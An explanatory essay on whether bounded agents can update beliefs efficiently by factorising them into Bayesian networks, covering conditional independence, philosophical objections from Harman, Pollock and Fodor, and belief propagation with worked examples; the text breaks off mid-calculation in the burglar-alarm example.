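# Factorised cognition: whether splitting beliefs into linked probabilistic parts lets bounded agents update efficiently

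## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Factorised cognition is the proposal that an agent with limited memory and time can still reason with probabilities if it keeps its beliefs in many small linked parts and revises them locally. In the textbook ideal, an agent instead keeps one probability for every possible state of the world and revises all of them whenever it learns something. No person or computer could do that for a world of realistic size. It is less clear whether keeping beliefs in parts avoids this problem, or whether actual minds work that way.

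Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, worked out much of the idea behind factorised cognition in the 1980s, before it had that name. The phrase comes from an informal outline on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI alignment researchers write. The outline sketches a series on Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked beliefs that Pearl developed, and lists "factorized cognition" first among the reasons to study them, followed by efficient Bayesian updating and then the guess that the brain is probably organised this way. It doesn't define the phrase, but the other reasons in the list make the meaning fairly clear.

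Ought, a research organisation, uses the similar name "factored cognition" for a different idea. In *Factored Cognition*, its project on deliberation with machine learning, many workers each take one small, mostly independent piece of a hard question without knowing the big picture. These workers need not hold or exchange probabilities.

### Beliefs as a table

A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent expects something to be true. An agent might have degrees of belief about three yes-or-no questions: whether it rains, whether the pavement is wet, and whether someone slips on it. This simplifies the introductory example in *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2000), which also includes the season and a sprinkler.

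An agent could have opinions about each of the three separately, but that would leave out how they hang together. The complete statement of its beliefs is a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values of all the variables. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations. With some invented but reasonable numbers, the joint distribution looks like this:

| Rain | Wet pavement | Someone slips | Probability |
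|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0180 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.1620 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.0002 |
| yes | no | no | 0.0198 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.0120 |
| no | yes | no | 0.1080 |
| no | no | yes | 0.0068 |
| no | no | no | 0.6732 |

The eight entries must add up to 1, so the agent needs to store only seven of them and can work out the eighth. From these it can calculate any probability involving rain, wetness and slipping. For instance, the probability of rain is the sum of the first four rows, 0.20.

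Computing the probability of some variables given observed values of others goes by the name of inference, and the rule that governs it is Bayes' rule. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, an essay on the psychology of bounded reasoning, states it for a possible state of the world *w* and a piece of evidence *E*:

P(w | E) = P(E | w) × P(w) / P(E)

The bar means "given". The left side is the agent's new degree of belief in *w*. The right side is its old degree of belief in *w*, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if *w* were the true state and divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

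Suppose the agent hears that someone has slipped. Nobody slips in four of the eight rows, so the agent sets their probabilities to zero. The other four add up to 0.037, and the agent divides each by 0.037 so that they sum to 1 again. The two remaining rows with rain now add up to 0.49, so the probability of rain has risen from 0.20 to 0.49. A full Bayesian update like this one goes through every possible world.

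### Splitting the table

The same joint distribution has another form. By the chain rule of probability, an agent can always build it up one variable at a time:

P(rain, wet, slip) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) × P(slip | rain, wet)

So far, this has not reduced the total of 7 numbers needed. The first factor takes one number, the second takes two (one for rainy days and one for dry days), and the third takes four (one for each combination of rain and wetness).

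The saving is possible because, in this simplified world, rain makes people slip only by making the pavement wet. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the agent knows the third, learning one of them gives it no further information about the other. Rain and slipping are conditionally independent given wetness. In the table, someone slips on one in ten days with a wet pavement, whether it rains (0.018 out of 0.180) or not (0.012 out of 0.120). When the agent doesn't know whether the pavement is wet, rain and slipping are far from independent, which is why learning that someone had slipped raised the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.49.

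The agent can therefore drop rain from the last factor:

P(rain, wet, slip) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) × P(slip | wet)

Now it needs one number for rain (0.2), two for wetness (0.9 if it rains, 0.15 if not) and two for slipping (0.1 on a wet pavement, 0.01 on a dry one). Those five numbers reproduce all eight rows of the table exactly. This is called factorisation, which means writing a joint distribution as a product of functions that each involve only a few variables. It is exact here only if slipping doesn't depend on rain once wetness is known. If people also run when it rains, and slip more as a result, the five numbers give a slightly wrong table.

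A graphical model is a factorisation drawn as a graph, with variables as nodes and links for direct dependence. The pavement example is a chain, rain → wet → slip. It is also a Bayesian network, a graphical model whose links are arrows that form no cycles. Each variable in a Bayesian network has a probability table given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The arrows often run from cause to effect, but they don't have to. Pearl and Russell point out that a network with an arrow from fire to smoke can represent the same joint distributions over the two as one with the arrow reversed.

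If an agent splits its beliefs into parts carelessly, the parts can contradict one another. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, considers someone describing three variables by giving probabilities for each of the three pairs. Usually no joint distribution fits all three. If the person gives probabilities for only two of the pairs, many distributions fit, and some questions have no answer. Tables that give the probabilities of each variable conditional on its parents avoid both problems. The agent can fill in each table separately, and the product of the tables is always one complete and consistent joint distribution.

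### Agents smaller than their worlds

Going from 7 numbers to 5 makes little difference, but such reductions matter because real agents track far more than three things with limited memory, time and computing power. A reasoner with these limits is called a bounded agent, a term that covers every person and every machine.

Striking out rows and rescaling the rest works well for eight rows, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the table. A hundred such variables, which is few for a model of the world, have about 10^30 combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years for one update. Storing the table is just as infeasible. Pearl raised both problems in his 1986 paper. With *n* propositions, the explicit table has 2^*n* entries, and finding the probability of a single proposition means summing over all 2^(*n*−1) combinations of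 the others. Davis, writing about psychology, describes the ideal reasoner as one who applies Bayes' rule to each possible world-state in turn, and then asks how creatures who must decide in real time could do anything like that.

The world is also too big for an agent because the agent is part of it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of such agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) start from the observation that an embedded agent is necessarily smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the world. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning begins with a large collection of possible worlds and rules some out, but an embedded agent has no room for even one of them. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that it will have to make updates outside the standard Bayesian framework. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World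 Hypothesis* (2025) formalises the same idea by modelling the agent as an automaton running inside a finite portion of its environment's state, so the environment has greater capacity than any agent it contains.

Factorisation can stop the size of an agent's beliefs from growing exponentially with the number of variables, but it helps much less when there are too many variables to begin with. A network with a node for every object in the universe would still be about as large as the universe, so no agent inside the universe could hold it. A bounded agent has to leave out most of the world, or lump it together, before it factorises its beliefs about the rest. The proposal is therefore best read as a claim about the variables an agent tracks, which some person or process has to choose.

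### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for factorised cognition runs as follows.

1. The full joint distribution is too large for a bounded agent to hold.
2. The world has enough conditional independence for a small representation to do the job instead.
3. The agent can update that representation cheaply by local steps, and the result is exact or nearly so.
4. The agent can find a good decomposition at a cost it can afford.
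5. Real bounded minds do something like this.

Arithmetic shows that the full table is too large, but the premise that the world has enough conditional independence is an empirical claim that could have been false. If everything depended directly on everything else, the chain rule would give a product as large as the original table, just as it gave 7 numbers for the pavement before we used independence.

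Even if an agent could store the joint distribution compactly, Pearl warned in 1986, it would still have the problem of manipulating it to get answers. The pavement chain avoids this problem. On hearing of the fall, the agent first revises its belief that the pavement is wet from 0.30 to 0.81. It then revises its belief in rain using only that new figure and the probability of rain given a wet or a dry pavement (0.60 and about 0.03). The answer is 0.81 × 0.60 + 0.19 × 0.03, or 0.49, the same as from the full table. But a chain of three is an especially easy case, and updating can be harder in larger networks with many crossing links.

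Textbook examples hide how hard it is to find the decomposition, because they come with the variables and arrows already chosen. An agent that had only ever recorded rain and falls would have to come up with the variable "wetness" itself.

### Two claims that can come apart

The first four premises together make up the efficiency claim, that splitting beliefs into linked parts lets a bounded agent update them within its limited resources. The fifth is the modelling claim, that people, brains or other actual minds are built this way. Either claim could be true without the other, but Pearl joined them from the start. The subtitle of Pearl's 1985 paper *Bayesian Networks* calls the networks a model of memory, and Pearl opens the paper by saying that the work grew out of attempts to devise a computational model of how people draw inferences.

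If the efficiency claim is true, engineers can build useful programs on it without a theory of the mind, and they have done so. Charniak (1991) lists medical diagnosis and map learning among the applications in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, an introduction for AI researchers. Charniak liked the name "Bayesian networks" because it doesn't specify whether the networks represent beliefs, causes or something else. Pearl and Russell regard them as representations of the world, not of reasoning processes. On that view, a network of diseases and symptoms can be right about patients even if doctors' minds contain nothing like it.

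The modelling claim could also be true even if the efficiency claim were false. Someone might hear of the fall, revise their belief about the pavement, then get distracted and never revise their belief about the weather. This person keeps beliefs in linked parts and revises them locally, but ends up with beliefs that no longer fit together. If a mind always worked this way, a psychologist would be correct to describe its beliefs as factorised, even though it updated them poorly.

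Minds may not factorise, even if they are under pressure to save effort and factorising saves it. Davis points out that for some problems, heuristics that are not Bayesian at all do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same limited resources. Evolution or learning could have settled on one of those heuristics.

An observer also can't settle the modelling claim just by checking whether people give the right answers, because an agent with the 7-number table and an agent with the 5-number chain give the same answer to every question about the pavement. They can differ only in which judgements are quick, which are slow, and which go wrong. Pearl made this kind of argument in 1985. He observed that people say quickly and reliably how likely a given disease is to lead to a given complication, but struggle to judge the likelihood of many propositions holding at once. If their knowledge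 were a giant joint table, the second kind of question would be the easy one, since each entry in the table is the probability of just such a combination. This is a good argument against the giant table, but it is weaker evidence for Bayesian networks in particular, because Pearl offered it as an everyday observation and not as an experiment, and because many other ways of storing knowledge in small pieces would produce the same pattern. Fifteen years later, Pearl and Russell still treated it as an open question whether the human brain contains any architecture resembling a Bayesian network. They knew of no specific work on designing a neurally plausible one, though they saw no obvious obstacle to it.

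## How many numbers a set of beliefs requires

The full table of probabilities doubles in size with each new yes-or-no variable. In *Change in View* (1986), a book on how people revise their beliefs, the philosopher Gilbert Harman took this as a reason to think that people mostly don't reason with probabilities, and shouldn't try to. An agent doesn't know what it will learn next, so to be able to revise its belief in a proposition whatever happens, it must already have assigned a probability to that proposition together with each combination of evidence that might turn up. A doctor who wants to be ready for any pattern of twenty symptoms needs more than a million probabilities (2^20) for a single disease. As Feldman (1989) notes in a review of the book, nobody could represent all these conjunctions in their head.

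Harman worked from a rule for uncertain evidence devised by another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Bayesian Epistemology*, explains the rule with Jeffrey's example of a gambler who thinks that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. The gambler sees dark clouds and becomes more confident, though not certain, that the course will be muddy. The probability that Mudrunner wins then becomes:

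new P(win) = P(win | muddy) × new P(muddy) + P(win | not muddy) × new P(not muddy)

This sum has two terms because the clouds bear directly on only one proposition. In the general version, described by Millgram (1991) in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, an agent with *n* beliefs adds one term for every combination of those beliefs being true or false, 2^*n* in all. Thirty beliefs would take about a billion additions. Millgram also points out that Jeffrey's own illustration, with three propositions, uses three terms instead of eight.

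Harman concluded in *Change in View* that explicit belief is mostly all-or-nothing. A person either has a representation of the belief in memory or doesn't, and reasoning adds or removes such representations. Harman allowed for degrees of belief only in other senses. For instance, an implicit belief can be stronger or weaker depending on how easily the person could infer it from their explicit ones.

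In *The Need for an Epistemology*, John Pollock, a philosopher who also wrote reasoning software, illustrates the storage problem with a rover on Mars that must judge from its camera whether the sand ahead is soft. Even a very poor camera, with a 10 by 10 grid of pixels and three colour readings for each, would produce 300 readings. If each reading could only be on or off, a table covering every combination would have 2^300 entries, or about 10^90. Pollock puts the number of elementary particles in the universe at 10^78. In *Probabilities for AI* (2009), he raised that estimate to between 10^80 and 10^85, but the table would still have at least 100,000 times as many entries as the universe has particles.

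Unlike Harman, Pollock kept probabilities, but he argued that any real agent knows only a tiny fraction of the ones it could use. It has to make up for the missing ones by defeasible reasoning, which means drawing conclusions by default and withdrawing them when a reason against them appears. For example, the rover takes the sand to be as red as it looks unless it has noticed that the sun is setting.

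Harman and Pollock are right about the arithmetic, but their conclusion follows only if an agent has no compact way to store the same distribution.

### The grocery and East Asian politics

Millgram replies to Harman that most beliefs bear on each other only through a few others. He buys his newspaper at the corner grocery, so his beliefs about the shop are relevant to his beliefs about East Asian politics, but only through his belief that the paper is an authentic copy of *The New York Times*. Once he has settled how probable that is, he can ignore the grocery when he thinks about East Asia. He doesn't need a separate probability for each combination of facts about the shop and facts about the region.

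Millgram concedes that Harman would be right about a system in which every belief bore directly on every other. He denies that our beliefs are usually like that, but he supports this with the newspaper example rather than measurements. He calls a problem hard in principle if even a vastly bigger and faster computer wouldn't help, and hard in practice if it is too much for whoever has to solve it. He argues only against Harman's claim that revising probabilities is hard in principle, and says the task might still be too hard in practice for human beings.

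He also objects to the step from "too hard" to "not rational". Suppose a student, John, has a mental block about mathematics and fails his final exam. A detailed enough computational model of John would show that the right answers were too hard for him. By Harman's reasoning, the methods that led to his wrong answers would then be rational for him, and we could excuse any mistake by anyone in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some Bayesians avoid this problem by treating the rules of probability as an ideal that people can fall short of. On that view, the size of the table limits which procedures an agent can run but doesn't change what counts as the right answer.

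### Counting the entries

To see how much Millgram's reply saves, we need the general formula for a Bayesian network. If the variables are x₁, …, xₙ, the joint distribution is the product of their tables, one for each variable given its parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A variable with no parents has an unconditional probability. Because the graph has no cycles, an agent can always list the variables so that parents come before their children. The chain rule conditions each variable on all earlier ones in the list, while the network conditions it only on its parents. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a claim about the world. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state the claim without using a list: given its parents, each variable is conditionally independent of all its non-descendants.

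A yes-or-no variable with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2^*k* numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. (The probability of "no" is whatever remains.) The usual illustration is Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm in a house, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone the owner when they hear it. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides give these tables:

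| Variable | State of its parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | (no parents) | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | (no parents) | 0.002 |
| Alarm | burglary and earthquake | 0.95 |
| Alarm | burglary only | 0.94 |
| Alarm | earthquake only | 0.29 |
| Alarm | neither | 0.001 |
| John calls | alarm | 0.90 |
| John calls | no alarm | 0.05 |
| Mary calls | alarm | 0.70 |
| Mary calls | no alarm | 0.01 |

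These ten numbers fix the whole joint distribution. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, so the explicit table would need 31 numbers. The agent can find any entry by multiplying one number from each variable's table. For example, the probability that the alarm goes off without a burglary or an earthquake and both neighbours call is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.0006.

The network needs fewer numbers because some arrows are missing. Neither neighbour can see burglars or feel small tremors, so their calls depend on those events only through the alarm. A call from John makes a call from Mary more likely, so the calls are not independent, but they are conditionally independent given the alarm, and the product requires only that.

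### One in a trillion

Pollock expected someone to propose a Bayesian network for his 300 variables. He replied that even if only one in a trillion of the probabilities had to be stored explicitly, there would still be 10^78 to store, as many as there are particles in the universe.

The division is correct, but a trillion is the wrong number to divide by. Suppose that each of the 300 variables has at most five parents. No table then has more than 2^5 = 32 entries, so the whole network needs at most 300 × 32 = 9,600 numbers. (The exact maximum is 9,471, because the variables at the start of the list don't have five others before them to serve as parents.) Another variable would double the full table, but it would add at most 32 numbers to the network. The proportion that an agent has to store therefore keeps falling as the number of variables grows:

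| Variables | Numbers in the full table | Most numbers in a network with up to five parents each | Share of the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 191 | 1 in 5 |
| 30 | about 10^9 | 831 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 3,071 | 1 in 4 × 10^26 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | 9,471 | 1 in 2 × 10^86 |

Even one in a trillion is extremely dense when there are 300 variables. For the tables to hold 10^78 numbers in total, at least one variable would need more than 250 parents. Pollock describes the 10^78 items as links, which can't be right either, because a graph with 300 nodes and no cycles can have at most 44,850 links.

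Pollock could still be right that some variables have hundreds of parents, as he argues they do in a puzzle about removing greasy blocks from a table. By 2009 he had come to accept that Bayesian networks sometimes solve the storage problem, but he objected that an agent must first know which propositions are independent, and that guesses about this easily contradict one another.

His example is a town where only commercial buildings may be grey or have more than one storey. Greyness and height can't be independent both among all the town's buildings and among its commercial buildings, although the two assumptions seem equally natural. Suppose 20% of buildings are commercial, 10% are grey and 10% are multi-storey. If the two features are independent across the whole town, 1% of buildings have both. Half of the commercial buildings are grey and half are multi-storey, so if the features are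 independent among commercial buildings, a quarter of those have both, which is 5% of the town's buildings.

A Bayesian network at least prevents the agent from assuming both at once. An agent that draws arrows from "commercial" to "grey" and from "commercial" to "multi-storey", and none between the last two, has chosen the second assumption and must accept the 5%. But the agent can't learn from the network whether that choice was right. The agent can build the network without first knowing all 2^*n* probabilities, so Pollock goes too far when he says it must know them. Someone can know that burglars don't ring the neighbours without knowing any of the 31 numbers in the alarm table.

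### Effects with many causes

A limit of five parents is too strict for some variables. A fever, for example, has dozens of possible causes. With just twenty yes-or-no causes, its table would have 2^20 rows, over a million, so the exponential growth that factorising is meant to avoid would recur within a single node.

Noisy-OR tables avoid this by assuming that each cause, when present, has a fixed probability of producing the effect, independently of the other causes. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. In the alarm example, a burglary alone triggers the alarm with probability 0.94 and an earthquake alone with probability 0.29. If both happen, the chance that both fail to trigger it is 0.06 × 0.71, or about 0.04, so the alarm sounds with probability 0.96, compared with 0.95 in the full table. When neither happens, the simplest noisy-OR gives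 a probability of zero, compared with 0.001 in the full table, but adding one number for unlisted causes corrects this. Twenty causes therefore require 20 numbers, or 21 with that addition.

The noisy-OR assumption fails when causes interact. If two drugs are each harmless but dangerous together, a noisy-OR table built from their separate effects will treat the combination as harmless. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides also describe a logistic table, which gives each cause a weight, adds up the weights of the causes that are present and compares the total with a threshold. A negative weight can represent something that prevents the effect. Each formula replaces an exponential number of entries with roughly one number per parent, but works only if it matches how the causes combine.

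### The direction of the arrows

As with fire and smoke, the arrows don't have to run from cause to effect. An agent could list the alarm variables backwards, starting with the phone calls, and still represent the same 32 probabilities, but it would need a different number of arrows.

If the arrows are reversed, so that the calls point to the alarm and the alarm points to the burglary and the earthquake, the network needs two more arrows, as the MIT OpenCourseWare slides show. One connects John's and Mary's calls, which tend to occur together and now have no earlier variable to account for this. The other connects burglary and earthquake, because once the alarm has sounded, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The network now has six arrows instead of four, and its tables hold 13 numbers instead of 10. With the order Mary, John, earthquake, burglary, alarm, every variable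 depends on all the earlier ones, and the total goes back to 31.

Adding a power surge as a third possible cause and Bill as a third neighbour widens the gap, with the causal order needing 17 numbers and the reversed order 29. Causal arrows usually give a smaller network because each mechanism in the world responds to only a few things. An agent that stored its beliefs this way would therefore have reason to care about causes even if it only wanted to save memory.

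### Why the world might be sparse

All these savings depend on most variables having few direct influences. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect this. He argued that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of parts whose components interact strongly with each other and only weakly with the components of other parts.

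Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If temperatures start out uneven, they soon even out within each room but take days to even out between rooms. Someone predicting the temperature of one cubicle over a short period can therefore ignore the other rooms. Over a long period, all they need to know about the other rooms is their average temperatures.

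He also explained why such systems should be common, using the example of two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption. Simon calculated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. He thought evolution, which is also subject to interruptions, would favour systems built from stable parts for the same reason.

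Physics also gives some reason to expect each variable to have few parents. Physical influences pass through the space in between, no faster than light, so what happens at a place in the next instant depends on what is there and nearby now. If a metal plate is divided into small squares, each square's temperature a moment later can be predicted from its present temperature and those of its four neighbours, which gives each square five parents however large the plate is.

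People's beliefs, however, are about things like elections and illnesses, which are on a coarser scale than small squares of metal. A description that is sparse at a fine scale may not stay sparse at a coarser one, because leaving out a variable links the variables it used to separate. Suppose the homeowner had no concept of an alarm and tracked only burglaries, earthquakes and the two neighbours' calls. John's call would then depend directly on burglary and earthquake, and Mary's on burglary, earthquake and John's call. These four variables need 14 numbers, only one fewer than their full table, while the five variables that include the alarm need 10. So whether an agent's beliefs are sparse depends on which variables it has, as well as on the world.

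Simon acknowledged that if some important complex systems are not nearly decomposable, people may have failed to notice or understand them. The systems we can describe would then be a biased sample of complex systems.

### Whether everything bears on everything

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that when scientists test a hypothesis, the relevant facts can come from anywhere in what they know. Botany could bear on astronomy, if someone thought of a connection. Fodor believed that ordinary thinking is like this too, which seems to rule out sparseness.

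*The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects this to a puzzle Daniel Dennett raised in 1978 about how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts. *Holism Without Tears* explains that Fodor's claim makes the puzzle so hard because, if anything could bear on anything else, nobody can limit, even in principle, which beliefs an agent ought to check.

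Beliefs about botany can affect beliefs about astronomy. Solar storms raise the amount of carbon-14 in the air, trees absorb it, and scientists date ancient storms by counting tree rings. A discovery about how often trees form rings could therefore change the estimated date of a solar storm, but it would do so through several intermediate beliefs about the age of a piece of wood and the carbon in it.

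Relevance of this kind takes very few numbers to store. If 300 yes-or-no variables form a single chain, each with an arrow to the next, then in general every variable bears on every other, as Fodor says, yet the network needs only 599 numbers. To undermine the premise, Fodor would have to show that beliefs often have very many direct links, so that large numbers of them still matter to one another after the agent has settled everything in between.

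Variables also tend to be less relevant to each other the more links separate them. In the pavement example, rain raises the probability of a wet pavement by 0.75, and a wet pavement raises the probability of a slip by 0.09. Rain therefore raises the probability of a slip by the product of the two, about 0.07. In a chain of ten links that each make a difference of 0.75, the first variable changes the probability of the last by less than 0.06.

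A Bayesian network supplies the kind of boundary that *Holism Without Tears* says can't be drawn. Once an agent knows the values of a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, nothing else in the network bears on that variable. For the burglary, this boundary contains only the alarm and the earthquake. But an agent often doesn't know all these values, and then evidence from elsewhere in the network still matters.

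Fixed links are harder to use when the relevance of one fact to another changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Weisberg's example of a jelly bean that looks red. Someone who has seen it and then learns that the lighting is tricky should become less sure that it is red. If they had learned about the lighting before looking, they would have had no reason to change their beliefs about the jelly bean's colour. Weisberg uses the example as an objection to Jeffrey's rule when it is applied directly to the belief that the jelly bean is red. A network can handle the example with two arrows, one from colour to appearance and one from lighting to appearance. The arrows stay the same, but lighting becomes relevant to colour once the person has seen how the jelly bean looks.

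This solution works only if the agent had already thought of the lighting. Tinted glasses, a coloured wrapper or a practical joke could also explain the red appearance, and each needs its own arrow. Noisy-OR tables need relatively few numbers even for a long list of causes, but they don't supply causes the agent has missed. Likewise, before anyone understood carbon-14, nobody's beliefs linked tree rings to solar storms. Fodor's point is therefore a more serious problem for an agent that has to discover its links than for one that already has them.

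Fodor also thought that we judge beliefs partly by how simple and plausible they make our whole view of the world. Simplicity in that sense is a property of the entire system, so it cannot be recorded in the table for a single variable and its parents. An agent could prefer simpler networks, but it would then have to compare whole networks instead of revising its beliefs one small part at a time.

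## How a network of beliefs is updated by local messages

In the pavement example, the agent updated its beliefs one link at a time, without having to go back to the full table. The same approach works on much larger networks and depends on some simple algebra.

### Summing in a better order

Suppose an agent tracks the level of a river over 20 days and wants to know how probable each level is on the last day. Each day's level has ten possible values and depends directly only on the level the day before, so the variables form a chain. The agent could work out the probability of every 20-day history and add up those that end at each level, but there are 10^20 histories, far too many to go through.

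Most of that work is repetition. Just as *ab* + *ac* equals *a*(*b* + *c*), which takes one multiplication instead of two, the agent can move each sum past the factors that don't involve the variable it is summing over. With only three days, the calculation becomes:

P(x₃) = sum over x₂ of P(x₃ | x₂) × [sum over x₁ of P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₁)]

The bracket gives ten numbers, one for each level on day 2, and each takes ten multiplications. After these 100 multiplications, the agent no longer needs to consider day 1 and can do the same with day 2. Over 20 days it does this 19 times, using 1,900 multiplications, and gets exactly the same answer as before. This method is called variable elimination. Ermon Group's course notes, *Variable Elimination*, state that for a chain of *n* variables with *k* values each, the work grows in proportion to *n* × *k*² instead of *k*^*n*.

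The order in which an agent sums out variables affects the size of the tables it has to build. Suppose a disease has 20 possible symptoms, none yet observed. If the agent sums out the disease first, it has to build a table covering every combination of symptoms, with over a million entries. If it starts with the symptoms, it never needs a table for more than two variables. On a tree, the agent can always avoid large intermediate tables by starting at the outer ends and working inwards.

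Variable elimination handles one question at a time, so an agent revising its beliefs about all 20 days would have to run it 20 times, repeating most of the same sums. Adnan Darwiche, in a history of inference in Bayesian networks, explains that an agent can save the results of these sums and get the probabilities of all the variables with about as much computation as one run. Belief propagation does this by treating the saved results as messages between neighbouring variables.

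### Two kinds of message

Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco introduce message passing with a platoon leader who wants to count the soldiers in a line. Each soldier hears a number from the neighbour on one side, adds one, and passes the result to the neighbour on the other side, so nobody has to see the whole line or organise the count. If the leader stands in the middle and hears "two" from both directions, the line has five people.

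In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), Pearl showed how to revise probabilities in a similar way. At the time, many AI researchers thought that a practical program for uncertain reasoning had to depart from the rules of probability. Pearl wanted to show that simple processors, one for each variable, could follow the rules exactly while communicating only with their neighbours. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he connected this to the brain, where no supervisor controls when each neuron fires.

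The processors exchange two kinds of message. A parent sends its child a probability message, which gives the probability of each of the parent's values given all the evidence except what came from that child. A child sends its parent a likelihood message, which gives the probability of the evidence on the child's side under each of the parent's possible values. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the parent's values, but the likelihoods needn't, because each is calculated assuming a different parent value.

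For a variable *X* with one parent *U*, an update goes as follows:

1. Multiply together the likelihood messages from *X*'s children. Call the result λ(x).
2. Use the parent's probability message to predict *X*. That is, for each value x, sum P(x | u) × (the parent's message for u) over all values u. Call the result π(x).
3. Multiply λ(x) by π(x) for each value, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the agent's new belief about *X*.
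4. Send *U* a likelihood message. For each value u, this is the sum of P(x | u) × λ(x) over all values x.
5. Send each child a probability message, which is π(x) multiplied by the likelihood messages from all the other children and rescaled.

A variable with no parents uses its unconditional probabilities as π. An unobserved variable with no children has a λ of 1 for every value, so it sends no information to its parents. If the agent observes a variable, λ is 1 for the observed value and 0 for the rest.

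The third step applies Bayes' rule to a single variable, with π as the prior. Pearl emphasised that variables in the middle of the network don't need a separately specified prior, because the messages from above provide one.

Pearl's 1986 paper illustrates the procedure with a murder trial in which one of three suspects is the killer. There is a 0.8 probability that the killer was the last person to hold the weapon, and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two suspects. A laboratory has examined the fingerprints, so the chain is killer → last holder → laboratory report.

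Based on the testimony so far, the three suspects have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of being the killer. The first suspect therefore has a probability of 0.66 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) of being the last holder, and each of the others has a probability of 0.17. The laboratory then sends likelihoods of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 for the three possible owners of the prints. Multiplying the last-holder probabilities by these likelihoods and rescaling gives about 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12.

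The node for the last holder also sends a likelihood message up to the killer node. The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75 for the first suspect, and 0.61 and 0.54 for the other two. These numbers are closer together than the laboratory's because fingerprints are weaker evidence of who committed the murder than of who held the weapon. The first suspect's probability of being the killer rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

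### Two passes through a tree

Murphy's *Exact inference for graphical models* describes a schedule for updating a whole tree. The agent picks any variable as the root, sends messages inwards from the outermost variables to the root, and then sends messages back out. Each link then has carried one message in each direction, which is enough to update the belief about every variable. A tree with *n* variables has *n* − 1 links, so the whole update takes 2(*n* − 1) messages.

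The results are exact because only one path connects any two variables in a tree. Cutting a link would therefore split the tree in two, and a message across that link can summarise all the evidence in the part it comes from. As *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) explains, messages that reach a variable from different branches come from non-overlapping sets of variables, so the agent can combine them without counting any evidence twice. In a graph with loops, the same evidence can arrive by several routes, so the results are no longer guaranteed to be exact.

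Variable elimination and belief propagation are closely related. In *Evidence Absorption and Propagation Through Evidence Reversals*, Shachter compared Pearl's belief propagation with a method that removes variables from the network and with Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's 1988 method. All three are the same algorithm when the network is a tree or a set of separate trees.

The work at each variable doesn't depend on the size of the network. By Pearl's count, updating a variable with three children takes 250 multiplications if all four have ten possible values. The processors can act in any order, or all at once, and still reach the same result. If they all work at once, the time needed depends on the longest path in the tree, which has only 18 links in a tree of 1,023 variables where each parent has two children. An agent that can attend to only one variable at a time still has to visit all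 1,023 to update every belief, but this is far less work than going through 2^1023 combinations.

These results assume that each processor can do its own calculations exactly. *RAMP* (2026) notes that this is possible for only a limited class of models when the variables are continuous. Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables are a convenient case because each message needs only a mean and a variance. Exact calculation is also possible for yes-or-no variables arranged in a tree, and researchers still use the algorithm for these. For example, *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (2026) uses it to compute the best possible prediction of the variable at the root from those at the outer ends.

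### The burglar alarm

Pearl's first version of the algorithm allowed each variable only one parent, so it could not handle the burglar alarm, which has two. Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* extended it to variables with several parents, provided that only one path still connects any two variables when the direction of the arrows is ignored.

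Suppose both neighbours phone. John calls with probability 0.90 if the alarm is ringing and 0.05 if it isn't, and these two numbers are the likelihood message from his call to the alarm. The message from Mary's call is 0.70 and 0.01. Multiplying the corresponding numbers gives 0.63 for the alarm ringing and 0.0005 for it not ringing, so the two calls are 1,260 times as probable if the alarm is ringing as if it isn't.

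The alarm's message to burglary also has to take earthquakes into account. If there is a burglary, the alarm rings with probability 0.95 when there is also an earthquake and 0.94 when there isn't. Since earthquakes have a probability of only 0.002, the average is 0.94002. The likelihood of both calls given a burglary is therefore:

0.94002 × 0.63 + 0.05998 × 0.0005 = 0.592

Without a burglary, the alarm rings with probability 0.001578, which is 0.002 × 0.29 + 0.998 × 0.001. The likelihood of both calls is then:

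0.001578 × 0.63 + 0.998422 × 0.0005 = 0.0015

The last step is to combine these with the prior probability of a burglary, 0.001:

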